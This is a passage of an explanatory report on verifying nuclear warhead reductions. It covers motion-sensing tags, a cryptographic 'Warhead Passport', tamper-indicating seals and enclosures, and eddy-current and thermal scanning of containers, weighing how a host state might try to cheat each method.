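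Suppose a state has 80 warheads, 40 at each of two sites, but declares only 60 and so has only 60 tags. If it keeps 40 tags at one site and 20 at the other, inspectors who choose the second site will find 20 warheads without tags. The state's best move is to wait until the inspectors announce their choice and then rush the missing tags to that site, which the motion sensor is meant to detect.

Once inspectors name a site, traffic in and out stops or nearly stops. In DeLand and colleagues' version, the host must then switch on its tags by a deadline too short for it to bring in more tags from elsewhere. A yellow light on a tag means that it has detected no illicit movement so far but has not yet run for the required period, perhaps 24 or 48 hours. Green means that the period has passed without such movement, and red means a violation. When the inspectors arrive, they check that each tag is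 authentic, possibly using a reflective particle tag on its case, and look for signs of tampering. They then count the tags and the warheads. The host may use any tag for any warhead, so the count does not reveal how individual warheads move between sites.

The sensor must detect a slow, careful theft without raising an alarm whenever a truck passes. DeLand and colleagues required the tag to report any move of more than one metre and to ignore anything under 0.75 metres, though they admit these distances were somewhat arbitrary. One reviewer pointed out that a host could push the tag a little, turn it around and push it again in the same direction, so that the two movements would seem to cancel out. The sensor therefore has to measure rotation as well as linear acceleration. Another suggestion was satellite positioning, which is accurate only to a few metres, but that is easily enough to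 show that a tag had come from a site many kilometres away.

The motion sensor and the case of the 2017 prototype each cost several thousand dollars. Alexander Glaser of Princeton and Moritz Kütt of a Hamburg peace research institute later built a version with five accelerometers for about $200. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes its motion detector. The sensors easily detected a push by hand but did not register a car driven over a speed bump beside them. For a harder test, Glaser and Kütt put the tag next to a commuter railway, because two carriages weigh about as much as a mobile missile launcher. The tag registered the passing train but correctly reported that the tag itself had not moved. According to Princeton University, the software could still detect a very slight push while the ground shook.

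These tests support the motion sensor, but the inspection also depends on someone making sure that the host does not remove surplus warheads from the site before the inspectors arrive. DeLand and colleagues call this essential but left it outside their project. It would be harder for warheads than for missiles, because a warhead fits through many more doors and into many more vehicles. The count also misses any warheads at secret sites. In 2017 the team still listed a live exercise and an analysis of the tag's vulnerabilities as future work.

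Critics most often object that a host could replace a real warhead with a mock-up and hide the original, while the tag beside the mock-up still showed a green light. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or measuring radiation from a random sample, but concede that these steps would give up some of the concept's advantages. The objection nearly rules out using the Buddy Tag for dismantlement. Because any tag can stand for any warhead, the tag cannot show that the object technicians take apart is the one whose radiation was measured earlier. The Buddy Tag is designed to reveal excess warheads, and swapping warheads for dummies leaves the count unchanged.

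### The Warhead Passport

Another proposal, from a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, identifies each warhead by its history instead of a physical tag. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) argue that a simple number would not be enough, because warheads look alike and their components change over their lifetimes. They also believe that attaching any sensor to a warhead would violate safety and security rules. But each warhead has its own record of dates, places and repairs, which the United States and Russia already keep in their inventory systems.

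Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, written with Daniil Zhukov, sets out the cryptography behind this "Warhead Passport". Whenever a warhead moves, undergoes maintenance or changes status, its owner adds a row to the record. The row lists the time, location, status, components, operation and staff involved. The owner does not send the row to the other state. It sends a commitment, a short code calculated from the row that hides the contents but prevents the owner from changing them later:

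$$C_i = M\big(H(\sigma_{i,1} \,\|\, x_{i,1}),\ \ldots,\ H(\sigma_{i,n} \,\|\, x_{i,n})\big)$$

Here $x_{i,1}$ to $x_{i,n}$ are the entries in row $i$, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a code that nobody can practically reverse. The owner joins a secret random-looking value, $\sigma$, to each entry before hashing it. Without these values, the other state could hash the name of every known weapons site and see which code matched. $M$ combines the codes in pairs until only one remains. One of the entries is the previous commitment, $C_{i-1}$, so changing an old row would invalidate every later commitment. Each hash uses both an American and a Russian standard, so neither state has to trust the other's.

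With each commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical certificate that the hidden row follows the agreed rules. One rule might require a rail journey between two sites to take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, the owner marks the row as an exception and explains why. In Perry's tests, producing a proof took about 37 minutes, including preparation, and checking it took about 0.025 seconds.

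The other state can also challenge an old commitment by asking for particular entries, such as the location and the operation. The owner reveals those entries with the values needed to check them against the code, and keeps the rest of the row secret. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that the team showed the system to American officials and other specialists in December 2022, using 50 invented passports.

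The cryptography can show that the owner has not altered a row since committing to it and that the row obeys the rules, but not that the row was true when it was written. Suppose a host records that a warhead travelled to the dismantlement plant on Tuesday, but the truck carried a dummy. The commitment is still valid, the journey took a permitted time, and an honest answer to a challenge reveals exactly what the host wrote down. A tag reader can calculate a code from a reflective tag, but an inspector beside the container can't calculate the passport code from the object, so the host has to tell the inspector which passport belongs to which container.

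Perry argues that both states have strong reasons to keep their inventories accurate, because an error could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon and foreign intelligence might expose a false second inventory. This is a reasonable argument against large-scale fraud, but it seems weaker against leaving out a few warheads, which a small group could track separately. William Moon, who led the technical team, acknowledged at the demonstration that the system followed only declared warheads and could not provide complete verification.

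Challenges help when the state making them already knows something about the answer, for instance from a satellite photograph of a train. Pomper and colleagues quote the cryptographer Martin Hellman's calculation that if 10% of the data were fake, 20 challenges would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry. This holds only if the challenger can recognise a false entry on seeing it, and a challenger with no independent evidence would miss every well-made one.

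Pomper and colleagues would connect the records to physical events by putting sensors on the trucks, railcars, cranes and trolleys that handle warheads, and on the gates of storage sites. Inspectors could then compare the sensor data with the passports. A host could still move an undeclared warhead everywhere with a declared one, so that both had essentially the same history. The team considers this complicated but possible if inspectors cannot count individual warheads. It therefore recommends radiation detectors that can tell them apart. At the demonstration two years earlier, Moon had described radiation detection as too expensive and intrusive.

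## Seals that record whether a container was opened

Inspectors can use a tag to confirm that they are looking at the right container, but they also need a seal on the lid to check that its contents are the same as last year. A good seal has a built-in tag so that inspectors can tell it from a copy.

### From the workshop to the laboratory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used the same metal cap seal since the 1960s and is only now replacing it. The seal is a coin-sized, two-piece case of copper and brass that encloses the ends of a wire looped through the container's latch. Its materials cost about a dollar, and most of its value as evidence comes from how people handle it and what they record.

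*TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (Tanner, Undem and colleagues, 2002) describes how a technician makes each seal identifiable before it leaves the workshop. The technician heats the bottom half on a hotplate, melts dots of solder onto its inner face, scratches a random pattern into the solder and photographs the result. The finished seals need protection even in storage, because a host who could reach them for one night might photograph the inside of a cap, put it back and make a copy later. Inspectors therefore need a count of their unused seals and a record of who has had them.

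At the container, the inspector threads the wire through the latch and the top half of the case, crimps its ends into a metal sleeve and snaps the halves together. The log entry must link the seal's number to a particular container, closure and date, because otherwise an intact seal shows only that something stayed shut. Where only host staff may handle the seal, Johnston and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance that inspectors may keep the used parts, which makes a swap easier to detect.

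A passive seal creates no new record between inspections. To check it without removing it, an inspector can read the tiny number on the base, look at the length of the wire and tug it. These checks can show whether the loop is intact, but not whether the seal is the original, because a counterfeit could carry the same number.

Checking the seal properly requires destroying it. The inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal to the container and takes the old one to Vienna. There, staff cut around the edge of the case without disturbing the base, photograph the solder again and compare the two pictures. They also handle the seal and look for anything odd, which Heidi Smartt of Sandia described to Nuclear Engineering International as "relatively subjective". The work takes up about two staff members. If most of the 18,000 or so seals that Smartt says the IAEA uses each year come back this way,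 each person checks about 40 a day, or one every 12 minutes.

Inspectors most need to protect the first photograph of the seal. If a host could replace it in the archive with a picture of its own counterfeit, inspectors would accept the counterfeit and reject the genuine seal. For the metal cap, the photograph also has to stay secret, because the host normally can't see the pattern without breaking the case. Secrecy helps less with a seal whose pattern is visible from outside, but the archive still has to be protected from alteration.

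Even when all this works, the result arrives late. If examination in Vienna shows that the seal is counterfeit, the host may have opened the container at any time since the original seal was attached, and the container may have moved since the inspector left.

### How the main types work

Fibre-optic loops let inspectors check a seal's identity on site. The Cobra seal replaces the wire with a cable of 64 plastic fibres. As the inspector closes the clear plastic body, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the cable emerges only from the uncut fibres, and a camera records the pattern of bright and dark points. Pulling out the cable or replacing it changes the pattern. In 2002 a Cobra seal cost $32 and its camera system $10,000. Tanner and colleagues found comparing the images tedious but saw no other effective way to verify the seal. Their camera could store only 63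 images, too few for the 70 seals they had to photograph.

An electronic seal can record whether and when a loop opened. A common design sends light pulses through a fibre loop and stores the date and time whenever the pulses stop arriving. This helps when the host has a legitimate reason to open a container between visits, because inspectors can compare the log with the time the host declared. The seal needs a battery, and the log needs protection against editing. These seals can cost a few thousand dollars each.

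The E-Tag, which Tanner and colleagues also tested, is an ordinary metal cap with a small memory chip inside, and it does not record openings. A handheld reader retrieves the chip's serial number, so the inspector does not have to read a number off the base. Johnston and colleagues class such chips, called contact memory buttons, as inventory technology and report that they are easy to copy or move.

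Frangible seals have a brittle body, usually of glass or ceramic, that shatters when someone tries to prise it open. To hide the break, an adversary would have to repair the body without leaving visible cracks or replace it, so the body also needs a random feature that inspectors can record. Rough handling can also break the seal, and the fragments may not show whether handling or tampering was the cause.

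Some adhesive seals apply the same idea to a thin film. The logo on 3M's Confirm tape is made with tiny glass beads in a brittle layer and distorts when someone peels the tape. Other labels change colour or reveal a hidden honeycomb pattern. These seals are quick to apply once someone has cleaned or sanded the surface, and in 2002 they cost between 5 cents and a dollar. But a manufacturer prints the same logo on every label, and a well-equipped host could probably print it too. An adhesive seal is hard to clone only if inspectors record something random in it, such as the fine surface structure that one laboratory photographed through a microscope. A reflective particle tag laid across the joint between lid and container should also work, since opening the lid would crack the resin.

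Engineers at Sandia have made an experimental loop seal that stains when someone tampers with it. Its small puck contains water beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that irreversibly turns dark brown when exposed to oxygen. Damaging the puck or pulling out its wire lets air in. A stain can begin to show within an hour and is very obvious within a day. The beads come in several colours, and their random swirl identifies the seal. The engineers have to assemble the seal without oxygen, and they had not commercialised it when Nuclear Engineering International interviewed them.

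For warheads, the host must also accept having the seal near high explosive. Passive seals have an advantage because they contain no battery or circuit, but the inspector's camera or reader contains both. The host might insist on operating the reader itself, or on moving the container elsewhere for the check. The last column of this table lists the objections a host's safety staff would most likely raise.

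| Type | Full check on site | Power in the seal | Reusable | Likely objection near explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | No | None | No | Few, apart from the crimping and cutting tools |
| Fibre-optic loop | Yes, by photograph | None | No | Powered reader |
| Electronic | Yes, by reading the log | Battery | Usually | Battery and circuit, as well as the reader |
| Frangible | Yes, if a reader can check its random feature | None | No | Sharp fragments |
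| Adhesive | Yes, if inspectors recorded a random feature | None | No | Sanding and solvents |

### What the IAEA uses now

In 2022 the IAEA began to replace the metal cap with the field-verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of its annual report for 2022, staff took 12 months to develop the seal and assessed thousands of variations. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. The inspector attaches it without tools, takes three reference photographs through a special lens and enters the location. On the next visit, the inspector takes new photographs and compares them with the originals. Inspectors get the result immediately and no longer have to destroy a seal to verify it. However, the reference images must be available on a device that inspectors carry into the host's buildings, so the device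 needs protection as well as the archive.

The replacement was still gradual in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had also started to replace the older Electronic Optical Sealing System and was in use at eight facilities in four states. Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time they were needed. That figure measures breakdowns, so it is weak evidence of how well the seals resist tampering. Inspectors also use Cobra seals, which now cost about $100 each.

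The annual report for 2022 says that inspectors verify nearly 30,000 seals a year. The IAEA's figure for 2021 is about 27,900, but Nuclear Engineering International, also citing the IAEA, puts the 2021 total at just over 17,000. The lower figure may cover only the metal seals that went back to Vienna.

### Fifty years in a Russian store

Warhead components may stay in storage far longer than the few months or years between safeguards visits. At the Mayak storage facility in Russia, built with American help to hold material from dismantled weapons, a seal might have to last 50 years. Tanner and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested eight commercially available seals for Mayak: the metal cap, the E-Tag, the Cobra and five adhesive labels.

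They took 70 of each type. If every one of the 70 passed, the team could be 90% confident that the true failure rate $p$ was below about 3.2%, because a higher rate would produce 70 passes in a row less than one time in ten:

$$(1-p)^{70} = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3.2\%$$

Lowering that limit to 1% would have required 230 seals of each type, which the team considered too many. The same seals went through most of the tests in sequence, so the later results include wear from the earlier tests.

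| Test | Conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Gamma and neutron doses expected over the store's lifetime | None |
| Temperature and humidity | Four days at −20 °C, four at 50 °C, then ten days of warm and cool cycles in damp air | None |
| Pull on the loop | 23 kg for one minute | 3 Cobras, 1 metal cap, 1 E-Tag |
| Jerk on the loop | 2.3 kg weight dropped 30 cm | 9 metal caps, 7 E-Tags |
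| Vibration | Loop seals on a shaking bench, labels on a loaded drum | 2 of 6 etched aluminium labels |
| Drop and abrasion (labels only) | Loaded drum dropped 1 metre, sandpaper dragged over labels | None |
| Static electricity (E-Tags only) | Repeated discharges at 17.5 kilovolts | 8 of 10 unreadable |

In a separate radiation test, six Cobras remained readable up to 300,000 rads. Their images did not become too dark to compare until 500,000 rads, about 250 times the dose expected over 50 years. The E-Tags did less well with static electricity, which matters because a person walking across a carpet can generate up to 35 kilovolts. The team did not consider this a serious problem because the tags' printed numbers remained legible.

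Most of the mechanical failures came from how staff had assembled the seals. Every metal cap and E-Tag that failed the jerk test had a wire sleeve with one hole instead of two, which was harder to crimp. The tool for closing the Cobras broke about halfway through the batch, and staff closed the rest by hammering the blade down with a screwdriver. All three failed Cobras came from that second half. The team thought every Cobra had passed until it compared the photographs and noticed that three cables had slipped back slightly into their seals.

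At a real storage site, inspectors would have to treat a slipped cable or a loose wire as possible evidence that someone had opened the container. If the log recorded which sleeve and tool the installer had used, they could at least judge whether poor assembly was a plausible explanation. It is easier to inspect the seal properly on the day it is installed.

Tanner and colleagues recommended the old metal cap for the containers. The E-Tag was easier to read, but its reader and software would probably be obsolete long before the 50 years were up. They recommended Cobras for boxes of monitoring equipment between inspections, and Confirm tape for short jobs such as securing equipment over a lunch break.

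The team tried seals on a full-scale mock-up of the covers over the storage shafts, known as nests. A Cobra seal did not fit. A metal cap seal did, but someone could probably lift the cover and put it back without disturbing the seal. The team proposed drilling two holes in each cover and welding a small box to the tube beneath, but understood that this would cost too much and delay construction. It concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work there, although the monitoring agreement required one. Designing the closure and the seal together would have been much easier.

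These tests measured wear, and a team at Los Alamos separately studied attacks on the seals. The tests were also entirely American, and the Russian side had provided no seals for them. Russian authorities would have had to accept the results before anyone used the seals at Mayak.

### Seals that erase a secret

A conventional seal must preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, perhaps years later. In the meantime, the host can try to repair the damage, alter the log or fit a copy. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues consider this a fundamental design flaw and propose the opposite approach, which they call anti-evidence. Their seal holds a secret from installation and erases it when it detects an opening. If the secret is still there at inspection, nobody has opened the container. After an erasure, the host has no damage to repair and doesn't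 know what secret to put in a copy.

Their Time Trap prototype is a small circuit with a battery and display, made from $8 of parts. It usually sits inside the container and works as follows:

1. When the user presses the start button, the seal picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535, based on the exact microsecond of the press. The inspectors need a copy of this key.
2. Once the container is shut, the seal measures the light level, temperature and battery voltage as a baseline.
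3. Every minute, it uses a hash function to calculate a two-letter code from the time and the key. The display stays blank.
4. If a reading moves too far from the baseline, the seal erases the key within microseconds, then parts of the hash formula. The display permanently shows the time of the opening and the code for that minute.

Suppose inspectors start the seal on Monday and open the container on Friday at 10:00. This triggers the seal, which displays Friday, 10:00 and the letters RF. The inspectors calculate the code for that minute from their copy of the key and also get RF, so nobody opened the container before them. If the host had opened it on Wednesday, the display would still show Wednesday's time. The host could replace the seal with a counterfeit programmed to show Friday, 10:00, but would have to guess the letters because the original seal would have erased its key on Wednesday.

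Each letter comes from a set of 13, chosen because they look and sound different, so there are 169 possible codes. The host gets only one attempt, and a blind guess has a 0.59% chance of being right. A host who knew the formula could narrow the possible keys to about 390 using Wednesday's code, then have the counterfeit show the most common code those keys produce for Friday at 10:00. That would raise the chance to roughly 2%. Longer codes would be harder to guess, but they would also require longer keys, because with so few possible keys, a single reading of a long code could reveal the key. In another of the team's prototypes, a voice names three foods, each from a list of 256, so a blind guess has about a one in 17 million chance of being right.

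The code is useless to a cheat once its minute has passed, so an inspector can report it to headquarters over an ordinary phone line. If headquarters has not told the inspector the correct code, the report also shows that the inspector looked at the seal. The Time Trap could also be useful in dismantlement. Technicians could open the container in the disassembly cell, out of the inspectors' sight, and bring the seal out afterwards. The time and code would show whether the seal had detected an earlier opening.

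All of this assumes that the sensor detects every opening. The prototype uses a light sensor, so the container has to be nearly light-tight, and a host who opened it in complete darkness might not trigger the sensor. Johnston and colleagues say the circuit can monitor up to 14 more sensors in an unpredictable order, including ones that detect the heat of a hand or the movement of a magnet on the lid. For the seal to work, at least one sensor has to react before anyone can reach the memory and read the key.

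More sensors also mean more ways to raise a false alarm. The Time Trap erases its key if the temperature changes sharply or the battery runs low, since either could be part of an attack. Inspectors cannot reliably tell a dead battery from tampering, which would be a serious problem over 50 years of storage. In a warhead container, the battery and circuit would also sit close to the explosive, so the host would have to certify them.

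The inspectors' copy of the key has to stay secret for as long as the seal is in use, because a host who obtains it can program a perfect counterfeit from cheap parts. With a leaked photograph of a Cobra, the host would still have to reproduce a random pattern in 64 fibres. Johnston and colleagues rate the Time Trap's security as high, but they call their ratings speculation because none of the prototypes is fully developed.

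## Enclosures that show a breach anywhere on their surface

Even with a perfect seal on the lid, a host could cut a panel out of the back of the container, swap the warhead, weld the panel back in and paint over the join. To rule this out, inspectors need evidence that no part of the surface has been breached, including the underside.

Making an enclosure that shows a breach anywhere on its surface is harder than sealing a lid. Smartt and Gastelum note that enclosures come in awkward shapes, that protecting a whole room or an odd-shaped object can cost too much, and that engineers have done less research on enclosures than on seals.

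### Housings, containers and rooms

The smallest enclosures are the housings of seals, cameras and radiation detectors. Inspectors usually own this equipment, so they can choose the material. The IAEA's newer surveillance camera has an anodised aluminium case, and inspectors check its inner and outer faces by sight and touch, according to *Novel Tamper-Indicating Materials* (Corbin, 2021). Even a tiny hole matters, because a thin probe might reach the electronics and alter what the camera records.

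Inspectors can order their own cabinets with a powder-based paint that makes repairs easier to see, but a warhead container belongs to the host, which may have to use a standard design and may refuse any change to it. Shrink wrap is one option that leaves the container unchanged. Inspectors wrap the item in several layers of film printed with different ink patterns, heat the film until it tightens, and photograph how the patterns overlap. A pinhole matters less on a warhead container than on a camera, because swapping the warhead requires an opening as wide as the warhead.

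Inspectors monitoring a room have to decide whether they want to know that the walls are intact or that nobody has entered. Special coatings can help show whether the walls are intact, but the size of the surface limits the choice of coating. Smartt and Gastelum consider reflective flakes workable on a small seal but not on a wall or even a large cabinet panel, because inspectors would have to check the position of every flake. Microwave beams or infrared sensors can detect a person, but the readings return to normal once the person leaves, so the only evidence is a log, which the host must not be able to edit.

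### Shells, circuits and sensors

The simplest enclosures have a shell that shows damage, made of a material such as anodised aluminium or brittle glass or ceramic. On each visit, the inspector compares the shell with its original undamaged finish, ideally using photographs of a random pattern in it. These enclosures need no power, but a careful repair may restore the shell's appearance, and an inspector may overlook a small repair among ordinary scratches. Heidi Smartt made this complaint about anodised containers to Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*.

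In the early 1990s, Bartberger, a Sandia engineer, tried to make such repairs much harder. *Passive Tamper-Indicating Secure Container* describes an aluminium box suspended inside a transparent plastic one, with a gap of about 1.3 centimetres almost all the way round. Inspectors can see the whole inner box without opening anything. The outer box locks permanently when assembled, and the plan was to line it with a clear coating that would bubble or tear if someone cut through. The inner box would have a random fluorescent pattern visible only under ultraviolet light. The plastic blocks ultraviolet light, so an adversary would not know what pattern to reproduce until after breaking in. Inspectors open the outer box with a circular saw in under three minutes. They can cut at almost any point, so a cheat can't count on the saw to destroy the evidence of an earlier cut. Each authorised opening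 uses up a plastic box.

Other enclosures have a circuit or an optical fibre running through the walls. The baseline is the circuit's normal resistance or the fibre's normal light output, and a hole that cuts the path interrupts the signal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's prototype Whole Container Seal is a conductive fabric with electronic nodes that measure its resistance. A drill could miss the path if the strands are too far apart, and an adversary might bridge the path before cutting it or reset the record afterwards. A dead battery also leaves a gap in the evidence. Housings for secure electronics depend on power too. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues report that a battery-backed circuit usually monitors them continuously.

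Britain's AWE and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked on an unpowered version for warhead dismantlement. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure* describes their idea of embedding optical fibres in the enclosure. As with a Cobra seal, the inspector supplies the light during the visit. *Fiber Optic Tamper Indicating Enclosure (TIE)* (Anheier, Benz and colleagues, 2015) describes a later design for protecting inspectors' equipment left at a host's site. The team changed it after exercises and added features that let inspectors confirm the enclosure is genuine.

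A sensor inside the container can instead monitor light, pressure or the way radio waves reflect off the walls, and compare later readings with one taken just after closure. It detects a breach only if the breach changes the reading. Opening the container in the dark could defeat the Time Trap's light sensor, and opening it in a tent at the same pressure could defeat a pressure sensor. The host could also restore the original conditions afterwards, so the sensor has to keep a protected record of any change. Cooling could look like a leak unless the device also records temperature, because the pressure in a rigid, airtight container falls by about 7% when it cools from 20 °C to 0 °C.

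### Scanning walls the host already owns

If the host won't accept a new shell or sensor, inspectors can scan the existing metal and compare it with an earlier scan. Sandia developed an eddy-current scanner for stainless-steel cans of nuclear material, including some intended for a vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. The vault would have had no utilities, so no cameras, leaving the can as the main boundary.

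The scanner moves its coil over the metal and records the coil's electrical impedance, which changes wherever drilling, plugging or welding has altered the steel's conductivity or magnetic properties. In *Eddy-Current Testing of Welded Stainless Steel Storage Containers*, Tolk and Stoker scanned the bottom welds of two cans twice each. The two scans of each weld were nearly identical, but the scans of different welds were very different. Someone who cut out the bottom and welded it back would therefore leave a new weld that did not match the old one. The scanner also detected a weld that machining had made almost invisible.

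For a harder test, the team drilled two 1-millimetre and two 2-millimetre holes in a steel plate. It filled them with plugs cut from the same plate, one of each size coated in gold to improve the electrical contact, and ground the surface until it looked unblemished. All four filled holes still appeared in the scan, although the gold weakened the signal.

The coil's frequency determines how deep it can look. In metal of resistivity $\rho$ and magnetic permeability $\mu$, a current of frequency $f$ falls to 37% of its surface strength at a depth of:

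$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}}$$

The steel Tolk and Stoker scanned has a resistivity of about 70 micro-ohm-centimetres and is normally non-magnetic. At the 2 megahertz they used, the penetration depth is 0.3 millimetres. The scan could find the plugs because the plugs reached the surface. The shallow depth also helps with a warhead, because the coil would reveal essentially nothing about what lay behind a thick wall, so the host would have less reason to refuse the scan.

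Tolk and Stoker had not tested whether readings stay stable over years, and inspectors still had to interpret the images with little automated help. Their design puts the scanner's hardware in its own tamper-indicating enclosure and lets inspectors analyse the data on their own computer, because a host that controlled the scanner could replay an old scan.

Flash thermography is much faster. A lamp heats the surface for an instant, and an infrared camera records how it cools. For a thick, uniform wall, the temperature above the starting value $T_0$ falls with time $t$ as:

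$$T(t)-T_0=\frac{Q}{e\sqrt{\pi t}}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat absorbed per unit area and $e$ describes how readily the material takes up heat. A spot that is 4 degrees above its starting temperature after 0.1 seconds should be 2 degrees above it after 0.4 seconds. A void or a poor joint holds the heat near the surface, so the spot above it cools more slowly than the formula predicts.

In *Active Thermal Standoff Inspection for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Cates and colleagues (2010) compared thermography with eddy-current inspection on a steel instrument case with plugged holes about 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 millimetres wide. Thermography missed the smallest hole but took seconds, while eddy-current inspection took about 20 minutes. The team first had to cover the steel in washable black paint. In aluminium and plastic panels, thermography reliably found a hidden defect only if the defect was wider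 than it was deep. It also found every 18-centimetre hole that the team had cut in tile and concrete and concealed with a cosmetic repair. This makes it promising for checking the walls of a dismantlement room, where someone could remove a plutonium core through a hole that size.

### Materials that change colour

Sandia has been developing a material that would make damage to a shell obvious without scanning equipment or patient inspection by eye. The Puck, an experimental loop seal that darkens in air, uses the same chemistry.

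In *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on O2-Sensitivity*, Smartt, Corbin and Livesay (2020) put droplets of the chemical L-DOPA in a sheet of oxygen-permeable silicone and encased the sheet in epoxy, which largely keeps oxygen out. When they drilled through the epoxy, oxygen spread sideways through the silicone and turned the droplets from pale yellow to dark brown within 22 hours. A hole on a hidden underside could therefore produce a stain that eventually reaches a visible side. This might take months, because diffusion over ten times the distance takes roughly a hundred times as long, which would turn 22 hours into three months.

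Most of the published test results concern the Puck. White, Parada and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks for testing (*Puck Passive Loop Seal*, 2024). One turned black on leaving the oxygen-free glovebox, and four more turned black when the team inserted the wire. The Pucks survived drops from 3 metres and a crushing force of 350 pounds. Four days at 40 °C had no visible effect, but Pucks at 55 °C and 70 °C darkened noticeably. The IAEA had asked for seals that could withstand −50 °C to 150 °C for up to three years.

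The radiation test matters most for warheads. Pucks touching a neutron source turned almost completely black in 12 days, so they could no longer have shown a breach. Pucks 15 to 20 centimetres away received about 100 millirem an hour, or about 29 rem in total. They looked unchanged and still darkened when drilled. A container surface that gave off 1 millirem an hour would take a little over three years to deliver that dose, and the test doesn't show what would happen after that.

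The Pucks also darkened with age. White and colleagues made 85 more, in 17 designs, and every Puck with rubber-like plugs for the wire aged significantly. Within three or four months, some were dark enough to look tampered with. In conference slides, White (2024) counts about 20 false positives after 128 days. The team suspects that the plugs dry out and let in air. Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after four months. This is encouraging for a full enclosure, which needs no wire, but a warhead may spend years in storage.

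A host might also drill through the material in an oxygen-free tent and seal the hole before letting the air back in. If the repair kept the oxygen out, the colour would not change, and inspectors would have to find the patch by comparing the random pattern of beads and bubbles with a photograph.

In *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances*, Rappe (2024) reported that the engineers had since made whole enclosures. The enclosure won an industry award in 2025, and Rock-Torcivia wrote that the team hoped to license it to a local business in autumn 2026. In *Tamper Indicating Material* (2026), Sandia National Laboratories offers the material in custom shapes and suggests pharmaceuticals and drug testing as other markets.

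These moulded enclosures do not help with existing containers. For these, Sandia has worked on a paint or spray containing tiny capsules that burst and change colour when someone damages the surface, according to *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response (Final Project Report)*. The chemistry proved difficult, as Corbin's slides show that one ingredient would not dissolve in the epoxy and that attempts to make another yielded only about 5%.

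Other materials respond to heat and chemicals, which most enclosures don't detect well. White, Sorge and colleagues (2024), in *Polydiacetylene Sensor Arrays as Multimodal Tamper Indicators*, put ten spots of blue compounds on paper cards and exposed the cards to 40 temperatures, solvents, acids and bases. The spots turned shades of purple and red, and a computer program used the colours to identify the general kind of attack for 97% of the cards and the exact cause for 80%. These were clean laboratory exposures, and the team had not yet tested how the spots age in ordinary light and humidity.

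### A choice for one steel container

Suppose a host stores a warhead for two years in a stainless-steel container 60 centimetres wide and 1 metre tall. Forklifts scratch the container, and its underside is out of sight. The host won't allow the container to be coated, and its safety staff won't leave powered equipment beside high explosive.

| Method | Main problem in this case |
|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | Scratches can hide a repair, and nobody can see the underside |
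| Colour-changing paint | The host refuses coatings |
| Monitored fabric or internal sensor | Needs power beside the explosive |
| Passive fibre wrap | Forklifts may damage it, and the host may object to the wrap |
| Flash thermography | Needs temporary black paint and a bright flash; a good weld may conduct heat too well to show |
| Eddy-current scan | Needs a powered coil close to the wall, and access to every side |

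The eddy-current scan looks best if inspectors scan the container while it is empty. They can take the baseline scan before the host loads the warhead and the second scan after the container leaves the disassembly cell. With no explosive inside, the coil is much less of a safety problem, and staff can turn the container over to reach the underside. A weld made during storage would still be there at the second scan. If the host substituted another container to hide it, that container's original welds would not match the baseline.

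Scanning the entire surface at the 0.63-millimetre spacing that Tolk and Stoker used would take about 6 million readings. But inspectors don't need to find pinholes. To catch any opening at least 10 centimetres wide, they can scan along lines 5 centimetres apart, because the cut around it has to cross at least one line. That takes about 80,000 readings. They would still have to scan the original welds in full, since a cheat could try to hide a cut along one.

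Scratches will also show up, so inspectors can scan a suspicious mark again at a lower frequency, which reaches deeper into the steel. The signal should fade if the mark is a shallow scratch and remain if it is a cut through the wall. To check that the instrument has not drifted over two years, inspectors could keep a piece of the same steel under their own control and scan it on both occasions.

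The main drawback is that the second scan happens after dismantlement, when inspectors can no longer measure the intact warhead. They should also examine the accessible sides before the container enters the cell, and ask for an eddy-current scan there if the host will certify the coil for use near explosives. If the host refuses, a breach could go unnoticed until the warhead has been dismantled, and until then inspectors would have to rely on the walls and door of the storage bunker.

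## Cameras, sensors and live signals between inspections

A storage bunker may stay shut for months between inspections. If inspectors return to find the seal on its door broken, they cannot tell when it broke or what left the building. Cameras and sensors that run while the inspectors are away can record both. They also make seals harder to cheat, because they send evidence off-site every second and the host has little chance to erase it.

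In civil safeguards, surveillance helps keep earlier measurements valid, so inspectors have less to remeasure, according to the European safeguards association ESARDA (2021). The IAEA (2016) says the cameras usually take still pictures at intervals, which saves battery power and makes review easier. The interval depends on how quickly someone could move the material. Pictures can be further apart in a store where staff would first have to install a crane. A forklift could take a warhead container out of a bunker in minutes, so a camera there would need to take pictures much more often. Software picks out the images that show movement, and inspectors compare them with the operations the host reported. Cameras cannot measure radiation, so the IAEA also uses unattended radiation detectors.

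A camera in a weapons plant could also reveal tools, staff routines and weapons outside the treaty to inspectors. *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) warns that someone could hide secret information in a large stream of data, and that a host may refuse to release encrypted data that it cannot read. Designers therefore try to send inspectors as little data as possible.

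### Following a container to the cell door

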